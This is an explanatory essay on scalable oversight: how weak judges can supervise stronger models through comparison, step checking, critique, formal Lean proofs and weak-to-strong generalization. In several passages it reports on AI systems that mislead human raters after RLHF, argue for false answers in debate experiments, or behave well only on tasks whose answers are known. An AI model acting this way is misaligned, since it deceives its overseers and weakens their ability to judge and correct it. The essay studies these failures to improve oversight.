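# Changing the question so that weak models can oversee stronger ones: comparison, decomposition and verification

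## Why direct grading fails, and what can be asked instead

Developers train large language models partly by having a person, or another model acting for one, rate the models' outputs. Training then makes outputs of the better-rated kind more likely. This method depends on an overseer, or judge, that can tell good work from bad, which becomes less safe to assume as the generator (the model being judged) gets stronger. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

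In direct grading, the judge sees a single answer and gives a score or a verdict. One alternative is task reformulation, in which the same judge answers a different question, such as which of two answers is better or whether a particular step is valid. The hope is that a weak judge can answer the new question reliably, and that its reply will still provide information about the quality of the whole answer.

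### What the judge is for

Selection is the simpler of a judge's two jobs. A generator writes several candidate answers, the judge scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as picking the candidate C that maximises V(Q, C), where Q is the question and V is the judge's score. V stands in for an ideal oracle, which would return 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, but is unavailable for open research problems.

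The other use of grading is to provide rewards for training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as reinforcing behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalising behaviour that they rate poorly. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers often train a reward model to predict the ratings, or have a language model do the rating instead. A grading mistake does more damage here than in selection, because the generator learns from it.

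It also matters which way a judge errs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds encouragement. That seems correct for scattered mistakes. But a judge that rejected every sound but unfamiliar argument would also do harm, because it would teach the generator to avoid unfamiliar arguments.

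If the judge cannot distinguish a good answer from a convincing one, training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave an early demonstration in which human approval rose after training, but correctness did not necessarily improve. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to optimisation pressure: training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch.

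How likely direct grading is to fail depends partly on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical result. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The difficult fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of the next model. Individual judges can also fail on crisp tasks, since a given reader may have no idea whether a proof is valid.

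For now, developers can mostly read what their models write. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, points out in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that much current practice depends on this, including reading transcripts and making training data. Once developers can no longer do this, he expects alignment work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

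### One proof, several questions

A generator may hand in a proof or program several hundred pages long to a judge who knows the field but could not have written it. Such cases now occur. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof consists of millions of lines of code and would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary prose.

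In direct grading, the judge scores the proof. Son and colleagues describe it as common practice for a model to write a short critique and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. To do this properly, the judge has to follow the entire argument. A judge who stops following it on page 30 will not find the error on page 140, and will instead grade the fluency, the layout, and whether the lemmas look like the ones such a proof should have.

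Suppose instead that the generator supplies two versions and the judge says which is better. It no longer needs a settled idea of what a 7 means. Developers often train reward models on comparisons like this, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

R is the score that the reward model assigns, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 1.1 raises it to about three quarters. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore never establish that the better version is any good, since one of two invalid proofs would still be picked as the better one.

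A narrower task for the judge is to check a single step, such as whether line 412 of a proof follows from line 411, or whether a function returns what its comment describes. The judge may be able to do this without understanding the proof's overall strategy, and developers can train models, called process reward models, to check every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the method has worked best in mathematics, where steps can be verified locally, and that open-ended work by AI agents often has no such steps. Someone must also choose which steps to check. If one of a thousand steps is faulty and the judge checks fifty at random, it has a 5% chance of checking the faulty one.

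When a critic searches for flaws, the judge can test the objections it raises and doesn't need to sample. For example, if the critic claims that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge runs it on an empty list. In the format that Elasky and colleagues study, a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge then rules on the solution. A critic's objection may be wrong, and a judge that accepts it without testing is only trusting the critic instead of the proposer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives the weak model the role of critic. The strong model revises its answer in response to the criticism, and the weak model never has to give a verdict.

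The least obvious question is whether the proof helps with a related problem. Son and colleagues built a method on this idea, which they call Consequence-Based Utility. They collect a small neighbourhood N(Q) of problems that resemble the original question Q and have known answers. A solver model reads Q together with the candidate solution C, then attempts each neighbouring problem Q* several times. The candidate's score is the solver's average success:

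U(C) = average over Q* in N(Q) of P(solver answers Q* correctly after reading Q and C)

One target question asks for a certain total in an algebraic structure built from a symmetry group of type D8, and a neighbouring question, whose answer is known, asks for the same total with type E7. One wrong candidate solution to the D8 question is mostly correct but confuses two quantities that are distinct in the theory. A solver that copies this confusion should also get the E7 question wrong, so nobody has to read the candidate to detect the error. However, someone has to write neighbouring problems with known answers, and a flawed proof can still help the solver if it contains a useful method.

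Mathematics offers another option. If the generator writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer checks every step, and the judge only has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the author claims to have proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and setting a, b and c to 0 gives a counterexample. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this error without being able to follow any proof of the theorem.

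Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can also take a lot of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard, expert-checked library.

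### A weaker model in place of people

To find out which of these questions a weak judge can handle, an experimenter must know when the judge is wrong. If the generator exceeded every human expert, nobody could check the judge's answers. Bowman and colleagues adopted a solution that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the specialists only score the outcome at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the literature. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software, where a user describes a program in plain language but cannot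 verify the result.

Two simplifications have since made the experiments much cheaper. Bowman and colleagues used questions with recorded answers instead of relying on specialists. Burns and colleagues replaced the human participants with a small model, so that a weak model stands in for people and a strong one for the future system. Most current work does both. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, have Gemini 3 Flash judge the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of visual logic puzzles. Working alone, Flash solves 12.5% of the puzzles and Pro solves 62.5%. The judge sees the puzzle and the proposed answer but not the solution, which only the experimenter sees.

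Experiments that substitute small models for human supervisors differ from the real problem, and Burns and colleagues list two differences that probably make the results look better than they should. First, future models will be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so a model trained on human labels may learn to reproduce those mistakes. Today's strong models have had no comparable training in imitating small models. Second, today's strong models have read a great deal of human writing in which people perform these tasks well, and no such record will exist for abilities that no human has.

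The dishonesty in these experiments is mostly simulated. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) concede in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that their experiments, like earlier ones on debate, rely on models arguing for a false answer because the experimenter told them to. A model with its own reasons to mislead might do so differently. It might also recognise tasks with known answers and behave well on those, a worry that Ansh raises in a post on the forum LessWrong.

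Choosing tasks is also difficult, because known answers exist mainly for crisp problems, while better oversight is most needed on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in for fuzzy tasks: tasks that a specialist can judge easily but a layperson cannot, and research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenter knows the outcome but the model does not.

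For reformulation, the worst mismatch may be between the abilities of small models and those of human judges. A new question helps by relying on something the judge can still do, and what a small model can still do may differ from what a person can. A tired mathematician may still notice the zero in the false Fermat statement, while a small model might miss it but check four hundred routine steps without becoming less reliable.

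### Counting the mistakes

An experimenter who knows the correct answers can check a judge's verdicts against them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard measures: the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

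A single accuracy figure can mislead. If a generator is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time, but it detects no errors. Its true positive rate is 1 and its true negative rate is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, the true negative rate matters most. If 10 of 100 attempted proofs are valid, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.8 accepts 9 valid proofs and 18 invalid ones, so two thirds of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

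Those rates describe the judge. A different measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), describes a model trained on the judge's labels. Burns and colleagues obtain it in three steps. They train a small model on true labels and record its score on the task; this is the weak teacher. They train a strong model, the student, on labels that the teacher produced, and record its score. Finally they train the same strong model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. Then

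PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The student has closed half the gap between its teacher and its own best performance. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means training on the weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. A student that scores below its teacher has a negative PGR.

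The PGR is too sensitive to small changes when the teacher's score is close to the ceiling. If the teacher had scored 78%, a one-point change in the student's score would have changed the PGR by 0.5. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues accounted for this by choosing a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. They also made sure that the teacher did better than chance. Because measuring the ceiling requires true labels, nobody can compute a PGR on the tasks that prompted the research.

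### Better judgments, or better behaviour despite bad ones

There are two ways to do better than the 60% teacher in the example. The first is to make the labels more accurate by giving the teacher an easier question, a critic or more time. This is scalable oversight in the narrow sense, and it usually relies on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. The second is to accept the labels as they are and look for a training method that makes the student more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues named this weak-to-strong generalization. It relies on the strong model already having most of the relevant knowledge, so that poor labels only need to elicit it.

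Ansh, whose post compares the two aims, thinks researchers should treat them as one line of work and mix the methods freely. He suggests, for example, that the model criticise two replies before a human rater chooses between them and says how confident they are. A reward model then learns only from the confident comparisons. The criticism improves the rater's judgment, and the filter helps the reward model learn something better than the average judgment. Generalisation also depends on evaluation in another way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that we cannot directly confirm that a model has generalised well to a task nobody can evaluate, so trusting it to do so requires either a good theory of when models generalise well or better evaluation.

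Which aim matters more depends on the use. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish oversight as a training method from oversight as a check while a model is in use, meant to catch a false statement or a harmful action before it does damage. In training, a student model may turn out better than the labels it learned from, but a check during use has no student, so its reliability depends entirely on the judge's error rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

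## The view that judging is easier than producing

Improving the labels requires a judge that can see faults in work it could not have produced. Jan Leike thinks such judges are common, and in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk he gave while at OpenAI, he stated the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example is a large program written by a language model. A human reviewer will miss bugs in it but can confirm one that a second model points out. He finds the same pattern outside computing, where spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could not build.

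Leike accepts that cryptography provides some exceptions to this view. For example, scribbling a signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is genuine. A listener replied that digital signatures work the other way round, since forging one without the secret key is very hard but anyone can check whether one is genuine. So whether producing or judging is easier can depend on the design of the task.

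Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, goes further and claims that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. He made the claim in 2022 in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano says that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. He expects the same to be true in fuzzy subjects such as philosophy, especially if authors have to justify their claims, though he grants that the evidence there is less objective.

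Several of these examples depend on certain conditions. Christiano's software reviewer can run the program and gets clear explanations and good tests from its author, and his hardware buyer can experiment on the chip. Critics asked what happens when the author is trying to deceive. He answers that a firm could probably build a useless chip that people believe is useful, but that this would be harder than building a useful one. He adds that recognising an argument against the fake would be easier than making the fake. That may be right, but somebody still has to find the argument. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offers counterexamples from fields where most of the skill is knowing what to ask.

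### Which tasks are easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei makes the more limited claim that some tasks, but not all, are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. The asymmetry reverses for a new diet, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is healthy would take years.

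Wei's "verifier's law" connects this to training. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he breaks down into five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can be checked at the same time;
- the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

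Fuzzy tasks by definition fail the requirement of agreement. Even on a crisp task, a judge who is easily impressed by fluent writing gives verdicts that don't reliably reflect quality. The law therefore helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, but it gives little reassurance about tasks where the only verifier is a weak judge.

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes marking a competition problem trivial, and good tests let people check code without reading it. Tests are more useful to a weak overseer, because writing an answer key requires knowing the answer, while someone who knows no method of sorting can still test whether a sorting program returns the same items in ascending order.

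### Short certificates

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that is short and quick to check. The certificate's length and the time needed to check it must grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within such a time limit without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

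A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Suppose six towns lie in two rows, with 1, 2 and 3 above 4, 5 and 6, and roads join only towns directly beside or above one another. To check the proposed route 1–2–3–6–5–4–1, the judge confirms that it visits each town once and that all six roads are on the map, then accepts it. The route 1–2–5–6–3–4–1 fails because no road joins 3 and 4.

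To check a proposed round trip of 20 towns, the judge looks up 20 roads, while someone searching for one by trying every possibility might have to go through about 61 million billion. Better methods avoid listing them all, but a standard one still takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n towns. For 100 towns that is about 10³⁴ steps, compared with 100 lookups to check a finished route.

The certificate helps only when the answer is "yes". If the generator reports that no round trip exists, no known kind of short evidence would always let the judge confirm it. Many claims that matter for safety are also negative, such as the claim that a program contains no back door. A judge can refute that claim by finding one back door but can't establish it just by failing to find any.

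A judge who can ask questions may be able to check harder claims. In the discussion after Leike's talk, an audience member cited a 1990 result on interactive proofs. It shows that a weak verifier who asks a powerful prover partly random follow-up questions can check claims well beyond those known to have short certificates, such as the claim that White can force a win in a game of limited length. The method translates the claim into algebra, where one lie forces the prover to tell larger and larger ones. The audience member had looked for an equivalent in ordinary argument but had not found one.

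### Learning to verify without learning to generate

Checking a route by looking up roads is a procedure that people designed. A judge that has to learn its task from examples might be different, since a model could conceivably need to learn how to produce good answers before it could recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this is not necessary. They study a reward model for which the worry is especially natural, because its scores come from a language model's own probabilities of writing each answer:

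r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) )

Here x is the question, y is an answer, π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. The paper calls r a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ more than every incorrect one. By the theorem, r can meet this standard even if training has multiplied the total probability of a correct answer by at most exp(δ/β).

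We can show why by multiplying the original model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then dividing all the probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. The division lowers every score equally, so each correct answer now scores exactly δ more than each incorrect one. If the original model found a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and exp(δ/β) is 10, the new model finds one at most once in a hundred billion attempts, even though it judges answers perfectly.

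The theorem assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect. It also shows only that such a judge exists. The construction uses the full set of correct answers, which no real trainer has, and the proof does not show that training would produce this judge.

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on pairs of routes, only one of which was a genuine Hamiltonian cycle. The model scored the genuine cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs from new networks, but it generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on. This is good evidence that a learned judge can recognize correct answers without being able to produce them. However, the training used correct labels, which a supervisor of superhuman work may not have. The team's other experiments suggest that reward models of this type rely heavily on particular wording and perform worse than a more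 conventional design when answers are paraphrased.

### Choosing, verifying and generating

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare how hard these tasks are in principle. They call one task at least as hard as another if a perfect oracle for the first could also be used to solve the second.

By this standard, choosing the correct option from a list is no harder than verifying a single answer, because an oracle that verifies can check each option and pick the one it accepts. An oracle that chooses can't necessarily verify, because it works only when the list is guaranteed to contain a correct answer. Choosing can also be easy because the options themselves contain clues to the answer. When the researchers trained a small model on the options without the questions, it picked the right one 83% of the time on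 a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

If a question has only one correct answer, producing it is at least as hard as checking it, because anyone who can produce the answer can check another by comparing the two. When there are many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. Someone who guesses at random and can check each guess needs |S|/|A| attempts on average, where |S| is the number of possible answers and |A| the number of correct ones. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two networks that differ in structure. Anyone can do this by drawing one with three connections and another with four, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can take far more work. Some tasks with many correct answers, such as naming an odd number, are still easy to check.

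Essays and research plans also have many acceptable versions, though these are a tiny fraction of what a person could write. The formal relations therefore do not establish whether such work is easier to judge than to produce. In practice, the language models that Chandak and colleagues tested were not much better at verifying answers than at generating them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

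Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Lean checks each step of a proof by computer, so readers don't run this risk with the individual steps. Machine-checked proofs are now the clearest success for the view that judging is easier than producing.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but almost nobody understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

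Checking such a proof takes four steps:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean and defines any concepts that Lean's library lacks.
2. The generator writes the proof as code, which Lean expands until every inference is explicit.
3. A program called the kernel tests each inference against fixed logical rules, and either accepts the whole proof or rejects it.
4. A further tool, Lean's *Comparator*, checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate, trusted file and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This catches a proof that assumes its own conclusion as a new axiom, or that fills a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. Users can also repeat the check with a second kernel.

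If the proof passes the checking software, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms, regardless of the generator's skill or honesty, unless the software has a bug. Length affects only the running time, so the method can handle the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17.4 million lines according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

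People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the original problem and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) adds, whether the result matters. Reading the statement can take little work. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe a 199-page paper from the October release about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the library's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room to hide a trick in the statement.

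Judging OpenAI's November result on matrix multiplication requires a careful reader to notice a difference between the paper and its formal statement in Lean. The 111-page paper proves that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) arithmetic operations and that no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compared the two versions. The paper allows algorithms to use division, but the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This could have been a serious gap, because a lower bound that ignores division might not hold for algorithms that use it. It matters little here because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division leaves the exponent unchanged. A proof-checking kernel could not have detected the difference, because the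 formal theorem is valid whether or not it matches the paper.

The mechanical part of the check needs much less expertise. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how a little-known group rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through two independent kernels. The proof is about 258,000 lines of code and uses no axioms beyond the standard three. Both kernels accepted it.

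Results without a formal proof have fared worse. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October results. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

Mathematicians have also understood some of what they could not find themselves. Decades of human work had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to about 2.371. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof of an upper bound of 9/4, and by the end of that month the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Maier lists others who re-proved or extended the result. This is the pattern Christiano describes, in a field where authors have to supply complete arguments.

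### The extension to alignment research

Leike most wants to apply the principle that judging is easier than producing to alignment research, which has no proof-checking kernel. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he named it among the many important tasks for which he thinks the principle holds. If he is right, people could have AI systems do much of that research and concentrate on judging the results.

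His 2023 talk describes how the judging might work. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate unaided. They then use it to help evaluate harder tasks, on which they train a better assistant, and so on. After one round, people could reliably judge any alignment proposal whose flaws they would recognise once the assistant pointed them out.

Leike raises the objection that training would reward proposals for looking good, and he does not know how to tell which tasks an assistant can be trusted with. He replies that if alignment ideas were no easier to evaluate than to invent, a researcher with a good idea could never convince colleagues, who would each have to think of it independently. This is a good reason to expect sincere work to be easier to judge than to produce, but it is weaker support for judging work that training has optimised to pass review. Colleagues can also be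 convinced by a wrong argument, as readers of Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem were.

To measure progress on real tasks without known answers, Leike suggests planting subtle flaws in real answers. Experimenters show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, then compare how often people find the flaw with and without an AI assistant. A listener pointed out that an assistant might detect the alteration without understanding what was wrong with the answer.

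## The view that a weak signal is enough because the strong model supplies the knowledge

A judge will mislabel some answers even with an assistant. Weak-to-strong generalization tolerates those errors, on the view that a capable model already contains the knowledge of what a good answer is, so the overseer doesn't have to be right about each output.

Burns and colleagues first made this argument for language models, in 2023. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. Weak labels then only have to elicit that knowledge, that is, get the model to use it when it answers.

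Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on that paper, are still pursuing the idea at Anthropic. Wen and colleagues, who include both of them, expect a general solution to help with problems whose results nobody can grade. When one of their methods gave no clear gain on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, they suspected that they had failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They may be right, but supporters of the view could explain any such failure this way, so the view needs separate evidence that the model has the knowledge.

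Burns and colleagues looked for this knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on true labels were right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for models fine-tuned on true labels. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on true ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. The weak labels, despite their mistakes, had made the correct answers easier to read from inside the model, although the probe still needed true labels to find them.

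The strong model might have this knowledge only because its training text shows people performing the tasks. The same team therefore tried image models that had never seen a category label in training. AlexNet, an older classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the weak labels. The stronger of two student models reached 64.2% when trained on these labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, a PGR of 0.42.

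### Two teachers with the same accuracy

Whether a student can do better than its labels depends on where the errors fall. Take a student that is learning to pick the better of two answers, and two possible teachers, each of which labels 70% of the pairs correctly. One makes its mistakes at random. The other always picks the longer answer, which happens to be the better one in 70% of pairs. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the labels, so what matters is how well each rule it might learn would fit them:

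| Rule the student might learn | Agreement with the random teacher | Agreement with the length teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 70% | 70% |
| Pick the longer answer | 58% | 100% |

The 58% is the sum of 0.7 × 0.7, where the length rule and the label are both right, and 0.3 × 0.3, where both are wrong. With the random teacher, picking the better answer fits the labels best, so the student can end up right every time, which gives a PGR of 1. With the length teacher, picking the longer answer fits the labels perfectly, and a student that learns this rule stays at 70%, with a PGR of 0.

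Random errors average out because they follow no pattern. If the student treats 100 pairs as the same kind of case, about 70 of the labels will be correct, and the chance that the wrong labels outnumber the right ones is below one in 10,000. The student's own knowledge helps because it determines which pairs the student treats as alike.

A student trained by the length teacher won't necessarily learn to prefer length. Ansh reports Roger Grosse's suggestion that the real structure of the data may be easier to learn than the labeller's biases. A student that can already judge quality well might then learn to prefer quality first, and length only if training continued. Burns and colleagues often saw this order with labels from real weak models, as the student improved for a while and then began to learn its teacher's errors.

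They also built sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different kinds of error. Students did much better than their labels when the errors were random. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned to reproduce them much faster than a weak model's ordinary mistakes. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak model's verdict to every question, so students could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards confident predictions, even ones that contradict the teacher, had raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it achieved only about 0.05 here.

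Real teachers fall somewhere between the two in the example. A weak model's mistakes depend on its input, so some of them will follow a pattern, but that pattern may be hard for the student to learn. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student sometimes improves on data with misleading cues, depending partly on how similarly the two models represent the groups in the data.

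### Why disagreement can measure the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Both errors are average squared distances from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. A student that still disagrees with its teacher therefore has a lower error than the teacher, by at least the misfit.

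The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem and can be illustrated in two dimensions. The truth is at (0, 0), and the student can only learn functions on the horizontal axis. A teacher at (1, 2) has a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. The student moves as close to the teacher as it can, to (1, 0), where its error is 1. The misfit between them is 4, which equals the drop in error from teacher to student. A teacher at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student ends up at (2, 0) with an error of 4, because the student removes only the part of the teacher's error that it cannot represent.

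The theorem makes four assumptions:

- the task is to predict a number, with squared error as the measure;
- any blend of two functions that the student can learn is also one that it can learn;
- the true function is among those it can learn;
- training finds the best fit to the teacher's labels.

Retraining only a network's last layer satisfies the second assumption, but retraining the whole network generally does not. A further theorem covers a student that has limited data and can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the approach to other measures of error. When Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict properties of molecules and to score school essays, the gain closely tracked the misfit.

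With the length teacher, a student that can learn the length rule has a misfit of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

The misfit measures a gain in accuracy only if the student is capable of learning the correct answers. When Charikar and colleagues had the strong model teach the weak one, the misfit instead matched the accuracy that the student had lost. This limits its use for tracking progress on tasks nobody can grade, even though measuring it requires no true labels.

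A gain also does not prove that the student supplied any knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can beat its teacher just by compensating for weak regularisation, the penalty that stops a model from fitting noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any built-in advantage, using a teacher and student that choose from the same set of functions.

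### How correct labels spread

The misfit theorem treats the student's limits as given. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains what could stop even a powerful student from fitting its teacher's mistakes. In the paper's example, a crude teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label.

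This teacher labels "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive but correctly labels the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer cannot match both labels. If most wrongly labelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases, matching the wrong labels would make the student miss many correct ones, so it fits the data better by ignoring the mistakes.

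The theorem needs a condition called expansion. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student could get right, and call its share of all correctly labelled reviews p. The group's neighbours must then include more than a share c·p of the wrongly labelled ones. For reviews of one true class, the bound is

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, d is how often the student disagrees with the labels, and ρ is the share of reviews that the student labels differently from at least one neighbour. The bound requires α to be below one half and d not to be too large. With α = 0.3, c = 0.9, d = 0.3 and ρ = 0, the student is wrong at most 19.5% of the time, although 30% of its labels were wrong.

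Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities for real film reviews, using a student that classifies reviews from a language model's representation of them. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and c was about 0.85. The bound on the student's error was 5%, and its actual error was at most 4% across five runs. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time, but c was only about 0.5. The bound was 37%, too high to guarantee an improvement, and the student's error was 35% in the worst run. This is only one small experiment, but the bound was lower than the teacher's error only for the class where the student corrected its teacher.

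The student also learned to classify reviews that contained "incredible" and "horrible" equally often or not at all, which the teacher had never labelled. Its error rate was at most 16% on the negative ones and 29% on the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A student that only counted words could have copied the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but it would then have learned nothing about the reviews the teacher hadn't labelled.

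*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces this spread to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels them using the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from the same examples and can then use it on examples that lack the easy one.

### What to ask the teacher for

If the strong model supplies the knowledge, the judge's accuracy is no longer the best guide for choosing which question to ask. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors. A new question could therefore raise a judge's accuracy from 70% to 75% and still produce a worse student if the remaining mistakes all favoured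 longer answers.

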